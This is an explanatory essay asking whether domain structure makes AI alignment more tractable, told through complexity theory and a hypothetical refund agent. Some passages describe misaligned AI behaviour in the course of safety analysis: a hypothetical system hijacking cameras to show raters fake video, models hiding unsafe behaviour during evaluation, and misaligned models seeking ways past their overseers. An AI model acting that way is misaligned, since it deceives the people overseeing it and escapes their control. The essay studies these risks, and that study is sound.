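# Whether known domain structure makes AI alignment easier than aligning to arbitrary values

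## Aligning a system to one task and aligning it to human values

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as people intend. Researchers define the term in many ways, and according to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, some of the definitions are incompatible. Under a common definition, a system is aligned when its goals, values and behaviour all match what its creators or operators intended. Scientists still understand little about what goals or values today's leading systems have, if they have coherent ones, so most of the research deals with behaviour.

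How much alignment requires depends on what people intend and where the system has to act. A shop that uses a program to settle refund claims wants them settled properly, and could probably write down most of what that means. A company that offers an assistant to the public wants it to act well towards anyone, whatever they ask of it. Computer scientists have proved that some versions of this wider problem need impossible amounts of computation, and that no algorithm exists for others. They have also found many problems that are hopeless in general but easy when the cases have some regularity known beforehand, and alignment may or may not be one of them.

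Aligning a system has three parts. People choose an alignment target, which is whatever the system is supposed to conform to, such as an instruction, an intention, a set of rules or human values at large. They write a specification, which states the desired behaviour explicitly so that they can judge the system against it. They then verify the system by showing that it meets the specification in every case the specification covers. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, instead divides the work into a normative question, which values to encode, and a technical one, how to encode them so that the system reliably acts as it should. The *Singapore Consensus* borrows its steps from safety engineering. It adds a step for building the system between specification and verification. It also adds validation, which checks that a specification serves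 the people it is for.

It is useful to keep the parts separate because each can fail while the others succeed. Gabriel recalls an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners by maximising its score. It kept going in circles to collect points and never finished the race. The agent did very well against its specification, a high score, and a verifier would have passed it. The fault was in the specification, which did not match the target. Großmann (2026) adds in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that people have to set the target before they look at the results. Otherwise they can describe almost any harm as unintended, and no one can test the claim that a system is misaligned.

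### From instructions to values

Gabriel lists six possible targets, two of which are kinds of preference. Suppose the program serves the manager of the shop.

- Instructions: the program does what she tells it to do. Told to clear the backlog of claims by Friday, it might deny them all.
- Expressed intentions: it does what she meant, which was to clear the backlog and treat the customers decently.
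- Revealed preferences: it does what her conduct shows she prefers. If she has always given in to customers who shout, so will the program.
- Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts, consumer law included.
- Interests: it does what is best for her, objectively, whether or not she wants it.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. Now the customers count too, and perhaps the couriers and the environment.

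Großmann describes alignment targets as ranging from narrow, task-specific objectives to broad, contested human values. What a system needs to know changes across this range. Gabriel thinks that to follow intentions, a system may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning. Preferences are hard to infer from behavior because many different sets of preferences would explain the same behavior, and emergencies, where getting things right matters most, are too rare to learn from. Aligning a system to interests still requires deciding how to trade one person's good against another's, and aligning it to values requires deciding which principles to use and who picks them.

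The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. A system can't carry out the instruction "Do what is best for everyone" without settling questions about values. A target is narrow when its content is narrow and the system has to apply it in only a few kinds of situation.

The most general goal is to align a system to arbitrary values. Gabriel calls one version of this the "simple thesis": engineers solve the technical problem once, and anyone can then load whatever principles they like. Such a method would have to work for the shopkeeper, a utilitarian and a monastery, in any situation they might meet. Gabriel doubts the thesis because the way engineers build systems may limit the values they can put in. For example, reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, suits theories of rights less well than moral theories that tell us to maximise something. Stenseke (2023)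 meets a related difficulty in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. He finds it hard even to state "do what is moral" precisely enough for a mathematical analysis, and he mostly analyses specific moral problems as one particular theory frames them.

### A domain and its structure

A domain is a bounded application with its own kinds of input, permitted actions and standards of success, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. The *Singapore Consensus* sorts systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain. It classes AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and has only the intelligence, and a robotic lawn mower, which has only the autonomy, as easy to control. It also rates the risk of a self-driving car escaping human control as negligible, even if the car outperformed every human driver, because its generality would be low. On this view, systems that combine all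 three properties are the hardest to align. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, similarly argues that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded, task-specific tool under outside monitoring, but becomes dangerous in an autonomous system whose operation changes the world the specification describes. These judgements about types of system don't establish how much easier narrow systems are to align, or why.

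Suppose an agent decides refunds for a shop using 20 yes/no facts about each case, such as whether the customer has proof of purchase, whether the goods are faulty and whether the parcel never arrived. The agent may approve the refund, deny it or pass the case to a person. Twenty facts allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 different cases, which together make up the state space, the set of all situations the task can present. If the shop's preferred decisions followed no pattern, the agent's specification would have to be a table with 1,048,576 entries.

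Domain structure means known facts about a domain that rule out some cases or let people handle many of them together. Suppose a shop decides refund claims using 20 yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,048,576 possible combinations. The shop doesn't need to decide each one separately. Goods that never arrived can't also have come back opened, which rules out 262,144 combinations. A single rule that sends every claim without proof of purchase to a person covers 524,288 of the original combinations.

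The domain is also limited to the situations for which the shop wrote its specification. If a customer writes that the heater she is returning has burnt her child, her situation is outside the domain, even if all 20 facts about her purchase are in order.

### How computer scientists measure difficulty

In complexity theory, a problem is a question with endlessly many instances. "Do these two numbers share a factor?" is a problem, and the pair 12 and 35 is an instance of it. Theorists ask how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows as the instances get longer. They usually count the steps for the instance of each length that takes the most, a convention described in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Computational Complexity Theory*. This produces a worst-case result, which may give no information about typical instances.

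Stenseke uses a salad bar to explain the two rates of growth that matter most. A customer who judges each ingredient separately makes 30 judgements for 30 ingredients and 1,000 for 1,000. This is polynomial growth, in which the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the input. But pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each taste good and be horrible together, so a customer who insists on the best possible salad has to imagine every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take 34 years to imagine at one a second. This is exponential growth, in which each extra ingredient doubles the work. Faster machines help less than one would hope. At a billion combinations a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take more than 36 years. Similarly, a computer can check the shop's million refund cases almost instantly, but if each case had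 60 facts instead of 20, a full check at that speed would also take more than 36 years.

Theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. The yes/no problems with this property form the class P. One example is deciding whether two whole numbers share a factor greater than 1, because Euclid's method of repeated division needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit of the smaller number.

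NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a number has a factor below a given limit. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a factor for large numbers on an ordinary computer, but anyone who has one can verify it by division.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula that joins yes/no variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of values. The shop faces this problem when it writes its policy and the agent's rules as formulas and checks whether the agent would ever approve a refund that the policy forbids, since one such case is enough to show that the rules violate the policy.

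The opposite question, whether the agent follows the policy in every case, is in coNP, the class of problems where every "no" answer has evidence that can be checked quickly. Here, the evidence is a single case where the agent breaks the policy. But nobody knows of a kind of evidence that is always short when the agent always follows the policy. This is a problem for verifiers, who want to show that the agent never goes wrong.

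PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose the agent and a customer take turns, each settling one yes/no fact per turn, and we ask whether the agent can prevent a wrongful refund whatever the customer does. A program can try every line of play while keeping only one in memory at a time, but it may need exponential time. The general problem, in which two opponents take turns setting the variables of a formula, is one of the hardest in PSPACE.

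A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every instance. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that deciding whether an arbitrary program eventually halts is undecidable. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what an arbitrary program computes, although such questions can still be easy to answer for particular programs.

An upper bound on a problem's difficulty is an amount of work known to be enough, because some algorithm needs no more. A lower bound is an amount that every algorithm needs. An inspector who can give the refund agent cases and see its decisions, but doesn't know how it works, can certify it by testing all 1,048,576 cases. The inspector has to test every case, because the agent might go wrong on any one that was skipped. The upper and lower bounds are therefore both 1,048,576 cases.

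The proven lower bound on the work a problem requires is often far below what the best known method uses. For example, the permanent of an n-by-n table is a sum of certain products of its entries. The determinant uses the same products with some minus signs and is easy to compute. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic proved a new lower bound on the number of additions and multiplications the permanent requires. Up to a constant in the exponent, the bound is exp((log n)^(4/3)), which outgrows every polynomial. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, which is vastly more, and the number actually required could be anywhere in between.

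Most hardness results are conditional. Calling an NP-hard problem intractable assumes that P and NP are different classes, meaning that some problems are easier to check than to solve. Researchers generally believe this, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, still described the question as open on 3 December 2026. Proofs that a problem is undecidable don't depend on this assumption.

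*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows that checking an agent's alignment in one fixed environment is PSPACE-hard for the worst specifications, and that checking it for all environments at once is undecidable.

### The argument in five premises

Results like these are the starting point for a five-premise argument that aligning systems within domains is easier than aligning them to arbitrary values.

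1. The hardness results concern all possible values, systems or situations.
2. Real domains exclude the hard instances.
3. People know the structure of those domains and can use it.
4. A deployed system stays in its domain.
5. The guarantees that people win domain by domain are the ones they need.

Premise 1 is a claim about what mathematicians have proved. A theorem about the set of all possible programs doesn't limit the refund agent's program in particular, but a theorem about every agent with 20 yes/no inputs would. Großmann argues that nobody can solve alignment in general, but accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a mathematical study of how humans and AI systems could come to agree, has a section on when alignment can be more feasible.

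Premise 2 has a precedent in satisfiability. The problem is NP-hard, but according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, people often cite it as one that algorithms can solve in polynomial time on average or on a large share of the instances that arise in practice. For the premise to hold in the same way for refunds, proofs and the rest, whatever makes the general problem hard would have to be absent from the cases that a real application produces.

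Premise 3 is separate because regularities help only if someone finds them, is right about them and has an algorithm that exploits them. The inspector who knows nothing about the refund agent has to try every case, even if the agent follows two simple rules. Computer scientists often describe structure with structural parameters, which are numbers that can stay small while the problem instance grows.

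Premise 4 moves the argument from theoretical problems to systems in use. The shop may well build its agent on a general model trained on many kinds of task, which could just as easily write a poem or give medical advice. Customers can type anything into the complaint box, and a guarantee about 1,048,576 cases doesn't cover what happens outside them.

Premise 5 concerns what the guarantees are for. The shop may have separate agents for refunds, prices and advertising, each meeting its own specification, and together they may still cheat customers. Großmann holds that alignment "does not compose", meaning that aligned systems can form a harmful collective, so people have to establish alignment again for the group, and again when the group deals with human institutions. People who worry that powerful AI systems will escape human control also want a kind of assurance that a correct refund policy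 isn't meant to give.

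## What worst-case results about alignment say

Premise 1 depends on what the hardness proofs allow to vary. They may vary the values people want a system to follow, the systems someone has to judge, the situations a system meets, or the opponents who try to make it fail.

### Values, systems, situations and opponents

The refund agent has three possible decisions in each of 1,048,576 cases, so the shop could conceivably want any of 3^1,048,576 policies, a number about 500,000 digits long. A method for aligning refund agents to arbitrary values would have to work for all of them, but once the shop has settled on a policy, the agent only has to be aligned to that one.

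Knowing the shop's policy doesn't tell an inspector how the agent behaves. The agent's behaviour is also a table with 1,048,576 entries, and it could be any of 3^1,048,576 such tables. The shop still receives the same claims, including some from customers who lie.

Lying customers need separate treatment because they can choose which case the agent faces. Suppose the agent goes wrong in exactly one of the 1,048,576 cases and the shop gets 1,000 claims a day. If every case were equally likely, the agent would make a mistake about once every three years. A fraudster who has discovered that case can produce it every day by lying about the facts.

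The published theorems differ in what they let vary. Most theorems on verification are about the worst-case system, while the bounds on agreement between people and AI systems depend on how many values, people and situations the agreement has to cover. The proof that checking alignment is PSPACE-hard even in one fixed environment is about the worst-case specification, so a shop would gain nothing by limiting the situations further but might gain a lot by choosing a simple policy. Other results assume an adversary. Großmann cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that, for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which matters only if somebody writes harmful prompts.

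### Guarantees about every case, the average and most cases

Guarantees also differ in how much failure they permit. Let L(x) be the amount the shop loses when the agent handles claim x.

- A worst-case guarantee: L(x) is at most c for every possible claim.
- An average-case guarantee: the mean of L(x), over the claims that actually come in, is at most c.
- A high-probability guarantee: L(x) is at most c for all but a small share δ of the claims that come in.

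Suppose an agent decides 999 of every 1,000 claims correctly and wrongly pays out £2,000 on the other one. Its average loss is £2 per claim, its probability of losing nothing on a claim is 99.9%, and its worst-case loss is £2,000. If the wrong payment were £2 million, the average loss would rise to £2,000, but the probability of losing nothing would still be 99.9%, because a high-probability guarantee doesn't limit how bad the exceptions are.

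A system that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but the reverse doesn't hold. High-probability guarantees fall between the two. According to a comment under Buck Shlegeris's post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), engineers who run websites routinely measure them, for example as the delay that 99% of requests stay under, but theorists have mostly neglected them outside a few areas such as learning theory.

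Average-case and high-probability guarantees both assume a certain mix of claims. If a fraudster starts sending in the £2,000 claim every day, the shop's losses go up and neither guarantee applies, because the mix has changed.

Good average performance is enough for some purposes. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano considers settings where no single decision matters much. Decisions about £40 refunds seem to fit this description. Developers can then train a system on the decisions that come up, without anticipating the tricky ones, and correct its behaviour before anything irreversible happens. This requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

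### Reasons to assume the worst

Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, thinks people have several reasons for assuming the worst in alignment and often confuse them.

One reason worst-case results matter is that something may be searching for the weak point. If ten clever people check a misaligned AI system's plans for hidden harms, the system will probably find a plan whose harm all ten miss. This can happen even if only a tiny share of the possible plans are devastating, because the system doesn't pick its plans at random. People who attack an AI system also choose their inputs deliberately.

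Alignment researchers also sometimes make pessimistic assumptions so that their methods will apply more generally. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. They knew that usually nobody does, but a method that withstands constant eavesdropping also works in every milder situation.

There may also be many unlikely ways to fail. Shlegeris doesn't expect a terrorist to join a data-labeling team and poison an AI system's training data, but he suspects there are 100 other scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

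A domain weakens some of these reasons more than others. The shop needs much less generality because its method doesn't have to work for everyone, and it can probably rule out many of the 100 scenarios, but it still has to deal with fraudsters.

Expecting things to go badly is also different from choosing to work on the cases where they do, a distinction Shlegeris credits to Mary Phuong. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) chooses to work on those cases. He wants to rule out "egregious misalignment", in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He thinks of a training method, tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces such a system, and repairs or abandons the method if he succeeds.

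Developers might train a system to predict what its cameras will show after it acts, ask people to rate the predicted videos, and have the system carry out the plan they would rate highest. In Christiano's story of how this could fail, the system understands the world better than the raters do. It takes over the cameras by steps that no rater would notice, then shows the raters fake video that looks better than any real future could. Christiano doesn't know whether this would happen, but a plausible story of failure is enough for him to keep looking for another method.

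He admits that this sets a much higher bar and that the task may be impossible, but he thinks it could be easier in some ways. Thinking of one story in which a method fails often takes less time than finding out how the method behaves in practice. He can also work with simple, extreme examples and doesn't have to forecast what future AI systems will look like. In 2021 he put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%.

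Christiano's worst case differs slightly from the one in complexity theory. A theorist looking for a network on which some algorithm runs slowly can describe that network completely, but Christiano's cases are stories about the world, which nobody can describe completely. He also rejects stories that contradict known facts. In one of them, a system predicted the world by simulating it atom by atom, which can't work because the simulation would have to include the computer it runs on. (He thinks a more complicated version of the story survives.) So even a researcher who insists on the worst case uses what he knows about the world to exclude some instances. Premise 2 relies on excluding more instances in the same way, using knowledge about refunds instead of physics.

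Tests can also mislead. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, in which case a pass may be a sign of deception. Großmann reports a 2026 experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts about evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that a test score can overstate how safely a model behaves, though it doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone.

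### How rare failures add up

A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times a day if people use it a billion times a day. To fail less than once a year on average, it would have to fail less than once in 365 billion uses.

It's also hard to check whether a system is that reliable. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million trials with no failures, and the trials have to resemble real use. For a rate below one in 365 billion, the tester needs about 1.1 trillion trials.

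At a failure rate of one in a million, the shop, with 1,000 claims a day, would see one failure every 1,000 days. But if a million such shops buy the same agent, there are 1,000 failures a day, even though the domain is just as narrow. Whether this matters depends on how much harm each failure does. A thousand wrong £40 refunds a day would cost the shops an average of 4p each, while a thousand fatal overdoses a day would be a catastrophe. Großmann adds that failures may not stay separate, since a system that copies itself can spread a single fault to many others, and that competition may favour systems that drift away from their targets.

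Navaie proposes a code for safety research based on the contrast between mainstream AI research, which rewards good average performance, and safety research, which has to bound the worst outcome. A score of 99.9% would be excellent on most benchmarks, but anyone claiming a system is safe has to account for the other 0.1%. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its main claim. Only one person coded the ten papers, so this is weak evidence about the field, though it suggests that independent checks are uncommon.

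Designers in commercial aviation aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't recommend a numerical target like this for alignment, which lacks accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions. Navaie takes from aviation only the principle that people should demand stronger evidence where failures would be more severe and harder to reverse.

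However, some domains have what Navaie finds missing. A shop can count its wrong refunds, list the ways a refund can go wrong, and notice when the claims change. It could reasonably set a maximum failure rate and check whether the agent stays below it. This advantage of working within a domain is unrelated to computational complexity.

Training may not achieve the rate, though. Developers usually train for average performance, and according to the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, this can fail to control the probability of rare and very harmful outputs. Current methods estimate that probability by looking for inputs that cause such outputs, but there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

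### Objections to the worst-case standard

A theorem about a whole class of systems doesn't limit every system in it, as Großmann accepts, so it matters who picks the system. An inspector who has to certify whatever agent arrives may well get the worst one. The shop's developers are better placed because they can build an agent that follows two simple rules and discard any agent they can't check.

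Developers who train a model have less choice over what they get. Shlegeris notes that gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to improve its score, isn't aimed at producing a harmful model. There may be rare models that would pass through training and then turn on people, but the risk depends on how common they are. If half of the models that training might find were aligned, developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. By contrast, a misaligned model that already exists looks for ways to get past its overseers, so blocking only some of those ways achieves little.

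So it can make sense to ask about both the typical model that training produces and the worst action a bad model could take. In the discussion under Shlegeris's post, a machine learning researcher says that one always has to choose which part of a problem to assume the worst about, and expects most such assumptions to make alignment impossible. For example, if the shop's decisions followed no pattern, a program that had seen a million of them would have no basis for predicting the next. Another commenter replies that a more modest aim can be achievable even in the worst case. No program can always predict well, but it can do nearly as well as the best rule in some fixed set would have done. The commenter hopes that "don't deliberately murder anyone" will turn out to be such an aim.

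In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people have set the standard for solving the alignment problem too high. He defines solving it as building superintelligent agents and becoming able to get their main benefits safely, without losing control to them. The agents don't have to share the values that people would hold after ideal reflection, which we would want of a system before giving it arbitrary power. The same methods don't have to work for the most powerful systems possible, and the solution doesn't have to last forever. Carlsmith reasons that people with safe superintelligent help could use it to work on these harder problems. If people avoid losing control of such agents but can use them safely only for limited tasks, such as mathematical research, he says they have "handled" the problem without solving it.

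In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) says that a system doesn't have to accept human control on all possible inputs, only in the context people care about and on the tasks they give it. He compares it to an image classifier, which can be reliable enough for real use even if it falls for doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person.

This standard leaves out arbitrary values and most imaginable situations, and I see no theorem above that rules it out.

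This standard is still hard to meet, because the system has to turn down every real opportunity to seize power, and at a billion uses a day it may meet many. The comparison with image classifiers also works best where nobody gains by manipulating the images. Carlsmith says that relying on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to refuse power "seems extremely dangerous", and that solving the problem in his sense wouldn't be enough to prevent a later loss of control.

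### Which worst cases a domain removes

An AI built for a known domain may not have to be aligned to the worst-case values, because the people who run the domain can decide what they want there and ignore what people elsewhere would want. It may also not have to handle some of the worst-case situations, if they involve combinations of facts that can't occur in that domain.

Known domain structure can rule out some of the situations an agent might face, but a determined opponent will look for the worst of those that remain and may find one where the agent still fails. Board games are among the narrowest domains, since their rules fix the legal moves and what counts as winning. Yet FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that superhuman systems in narrow domains, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, are highly vulnerable to adversarial attack.

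A domain also cannot remove a hidden flaw in the system, because the domain's definition doesn't describe how the system works inside. It may make the flaw easier to find. If the refund agent reads only the 20 facts and always gives the same answer to the same facts, an inspector can find the flaw by trying every case. If it also reads a message of 100 letters and spaces from the customer, there are about 10^143 possible messages, and any of them might set off the flaw. The shop can still limit the damage by restricting the agent to its three permitted actions, so that the worst a fraudster or a flaw can cause is a wrong decision about a refund.

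## How structure makes hard computational problems easier

Even if a refund agent has too many possible cases to test one by one, an inspector may find a quicker way to check it, depending on how its rules connect the facts. Computer scientists have studied this most closely for satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes/no values makes a formula true.

### Two kinds of easy formula

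Theorists usually write the formula as a list of clauses that must all be true. A clause consists of one or more parts joined by "or", each a variable or its negation. Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that it belongs to NP and is NP-hard, even if no clause has more than three parts. *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (Gaspers and Szeider, 2011) notes that the fastest method then known to work on every such formula could need about 1.308^n steps for n variables, which for 250 variables is far more than the number of nanoseconds the sun will last.

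The problem becomes easy if every clause has at most two parts, because ruling out one part forces the other. Suppose the shop has three rules for a certain kind of claim:

- The agent approves the claim or passes it to a person.
- It approves the claim only if the goods are faulty.
- It passes the claim to a person only if the goods cost more than £100.

Each rule is a two-part clause. The second, for example, means "the agent doesn't approve the claim, or the goods are faulty". Suppose a customer returns a £40 lamp that works. The agent can't approve the claim, so it has to pass the claim to a person. But it can do that only if the lamp cost more than £100, which it didn't. The agent therefore can't obey all three rules, and the shop found this out by following one chain of consequences.

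An algorithm can do the same for any formula of this kind. It picks a value for a variable and follows the consequences. If they contradict each other, it tries the opposite value, and if that fails too, the formula has no solution. If there is no contradiction, the algorithm never has to revisit the values it has set, because the remaining clauses don't contain any of those variables. With n variables, it follows at most 2n chains of consequences. But in a clause with three parts, ruling out one part still leaves a choice between the other two, and these choices multiply from clause to clause.

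Horn clauses are also easy. A Horn clause may have any number of parts, but at most one of them is a variable without "not" in front of it. In practice these are rules that say "if A and B, then C" or "A and B are never both true". Suppose the shop has these rules:

- If tracking shows no delivery and the customer has proof of purchase, the shop owes a refund.
- If the shop owes a refund, the agent approves the claim.
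- The agent never approves a claim from a blocked account.

A customer with a blocked account has proof of purchase, and tracking shows no delivery. The algorithm starts with only these three facts set to "yes" and applies the rules until nothing changes. It derives that the shop owes a refund and then that the agent approves the claim, which breaks the last rule. The rules forced every step, so no other values would satisfy them. If the account weren't blocked, the algorithm would stop without a contradiction, and its values would satisfy all the rules. Each round turns at least one more variable to "yes", so n variables need at most n rounds.

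A shop that writes its whole policy in Horn clauses can check thousands of rules for contradictions quickly. But it can't use a rule like "approve the claim or pass it to a person", which has two positive parts.

### Structural parameters

Researchers have found dozens of easy classes of formula, but Gaspers and Szeider say that a formula from a real application is unlikely to belong to one of them exactly. It may be close to one, though, and its distance from that class can serve as a structural parameter.

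In the travelling salesperson problem, a salesperson has to visit a number of cities and return home without exceeding some total distance. Deciding whether such a route exists is NP-hard in general. But *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* points out that the problem is almost trivial if all the cities lie on a circle, and still fairly easy if a few lie inside it. The structural parameter here is the number of cities inside the circle.

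A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in at most f(k)·n^c steps, where n is the size of the instance, k is the structural parameter, c is a constant, and f is a function that doesn't depend on n. The function f may grow exponentially or faster, so the problem can still be impractical to solve when k is large. But if k stays small, the number of steps grows only polynomially with n.

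One such parameter for satisfiability is the size of a backdoor, a set of variables that makes the formula easy to solve once they have values, whatever those values are. An algorithm that knows a backdoor of k variables only has to solve 2^k easy formulas. Suppose a policy about 60 facts would consist entirely of Horn clauses if 8 of the facts were settled. The shop can check it with 256 quick calculations, although there are about 10^18 possible cases.

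Another parameter is treewidth, which measures how closely a network resembles a tree. To find the treewidth of a formula, draw a dot for each variable and join two dots if their variables share a clause. Then sort the variables into overlapping groups, called bags, and connect the bags in a tree so that:

- every variable is in at least one bag
- any two joined variables are together in at least one bag
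- the bags containing any given variable form one connected piece of the tree.

The width of an arrangement is the number of variables in its largest bag, minus one. The treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement. If the variables form a line and each shares clauses only with its neighbors, bags of two are enough and the treewidth is 1. If every one of the n variables shares a clause with every other, they must all go in one bag and the treewidth is n − 1.

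An algorithm can work through the tree from its leaves inwards. For each bag, it lists the combinations of values for the bag's variables that satisfy the clauses there and are consistent with the lists from the bags further out. It never has to consider all the variables together, so it takes roughly 2^k·n steps for treewidth k, ignoring smaller factors.

For k = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 1,024 × 10,000 = 10,240,000 steps, which takes about a hundredth of a second at a billion steps a second. Trying every combination would take 2^10,000 steps, a number with 3,011 digits. The algorithm is fast only when the treewidth is small. With k = 50 and the same 10,000 variables, it would take about 357 years.

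The shop's policy might have a small treewidth if the rules about delivery, payment and the condition of the goods shared only a few facts. But a rule that refuses any claim that "looks suspicious as a whole" could depend on every fact at once, in which case small bags might not exist.

### Why solvers succeed on industrial formulas

Engineers who check computer chips and software often turn their questions into satisfiability problems. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that programs called solvers routinely settle these problems even when they have millions of variables.

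Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver gives a variable a value and follows the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backs up. A single added clause can eliminate a vast number of cases.

*On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) explains why satisfiability is hard on average for clause-learning solvers, not just in rare cases. When a formula has no solution, the clauses the solver has learnt form a proof of this. The proof uses one rule, resolution, which infers "w or u" from "v or w" and "not v or u". The solver can't finish faster than the length of the shortest such proof allows, and random formulas with certain ratios of clauses to variables nearly always need exponentially long proofs. So the formulas that engineers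 produce must be unusual in some way that makes them easier to solve.

Singh and colleagues report that industrial formulas typically have large treewidth but that solvers still handle them easily, so small treewidth doesn't explain why.

The evidence on backdoors is mixed. Mull and colleagues mention experiments that found small backdoors in some structured formulas and a correlation between backdoor size and solver performance, but they add that backdoor size is so hard to estimate that the formulas tested may not be typical of large industrial ones. Summarising the evidence ten years later, Singh and colleagues say that industrial formulas often have large backdoors and that backdoor size correlates only weakly with solving time. Backdoors can also be hard to find. Gaspers and Szeider report a fixed-parameter method for finding small sets of variables that leave only Horn or two-literal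 clauses, whatever values the variables take. Theorists doubt that such a method exists when the remaining formula can be any that a solver's own simple steps can settle, because that search is so hard.

Community structure is another candidate. A formula has it if its variables fall into clusters and few clauses link one cluster to another. Researchers have found much more of it in industrial formulas than in random ones, and solvers tend to be faster where there is more of it. But Mull and colleagues proved that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with excellent community structure. Their construction is simple:

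1. Take any hard formula and add a new variable.
2. Add clauses that link all the old variables to each other but are true whenever the new variable is. They don't affect whether the formula has a solution.
3. Make 100 copies of the result, with different variable names in each.

The copies have no clauses in common, so they are perfect communities. The formula scores at least 0.99 on the usual measure of community structure, which can't exceed 1. Yet deciding whether it has a solution is exactly as hard as before.

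This formula is artificial, so Mull and colleagues also studied random formulas that other researchers had designed to resemble industrial ones. They proved that solvers need exponential time on nearly all the unsolvable formulas if there are few communities. The proof requires the number of communities to grow more slowly than n^(1/10), where n is the number of variables. This bound is only about 4 for a million variables, but their experiments suggest that the result holds for many more communities.

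Singh and colleagues propose a newer explanation, which they call a proofdoor. Suppose someone cuts an unsolvable formula into chunks and works through them in order, keeping only a summary of what the chunks so far imply. The summary is itself a list of clauses. Let each summary have at most c clauses, each of which depends on at most s clauses of the previous summary, and let there be m chunks. Let w be the largest pathwidth of a chunk, which is like treewidth except that the bags form a line. Then the formula has a resolution proof whose length is at most proportional to

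n · 3^(w+s) · m · c.

If w and s grow no faster than the logarithm of n, and m and c no faster than n, the length is polynomial. Singh and colleagues proved that this applies to formulas that check whether a circuit gives the same result for x + y as for y + x when x and y are in the format computers use for fractions. These formulas have large pathwidth as a whole, so the older theory doesn't explain why they are easy.

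The new theory has limits too. Some ways of cutting up arithmetic formulas make the summaries exponentially long, and deciding whether a good proofdoor exists is NP-hard. The result about solvers assumes that the solver makes the right choices. Singh and colleagues conclude that no parameter known before theirs both describes real formulas and guarantees short proofs, but they claim to explain only some formulas from circuit verification.

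Industrial satisfiability is therefore good evidence for premise 2, since real applications seem to avoid the hard instances. It is weaker evidence for premise 3, because people have algorithms that exploit the structure but can't say exactly what the structure is. Engineers can accept this because a solver's answer comes with evidence, either values that satisfy the formula or a proof that there are none, and if the formula is too hard, the solver runs out of time. A model trained to settle refunds returns a decision for hard claims as well as easy ones, without any warning that a claim was too hard.

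### Analysis beyond the worst case

Satisfiability is one of several problems where the worst case is a poor guide. Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, describes a research programme that looks for better guides. He values worst-case guarantees where they are available, especially for general-purpose algorithms, because users don't need to know which inputs matter to them. But such guarantees are impossible for many problems, and which algorithm is best for an application often depends on some property of that application's data.

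His most famous example is linear programming, finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are linear, such as the cheapest way to divide parcels among couriers. George Dantzig's simplex method from the 1940s moves from one corner of the set of permitted plans to a better one until it can't improve. It routinely solves problems with millions of variables, even though Klee and Minty constructed problems in 1972 on which it takes exponential time. The ellipsoid method, the first with a polynomial guarantee, is much slower in practice, so choosing by the worst case would have meant picking the wrong algorithm.

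Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng resolved this puzzle with smoothed analysis. An adversary chooses any input x, and then nature changes its numbers slightly at random. The smoothed running time is

max over x of E[T(x + noise)],

where T is the running time and E is the average over the noise. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method takes polynomial time by this measure. The bad inputs are so isolated that a small disturbance usually moves the problem away from them. Real inputs contain measurement errors and guesses, which plausibly have a similar effect. This argument works for prices and delivery times, but there is no slight change to the fact that a customer has proof of purchase.

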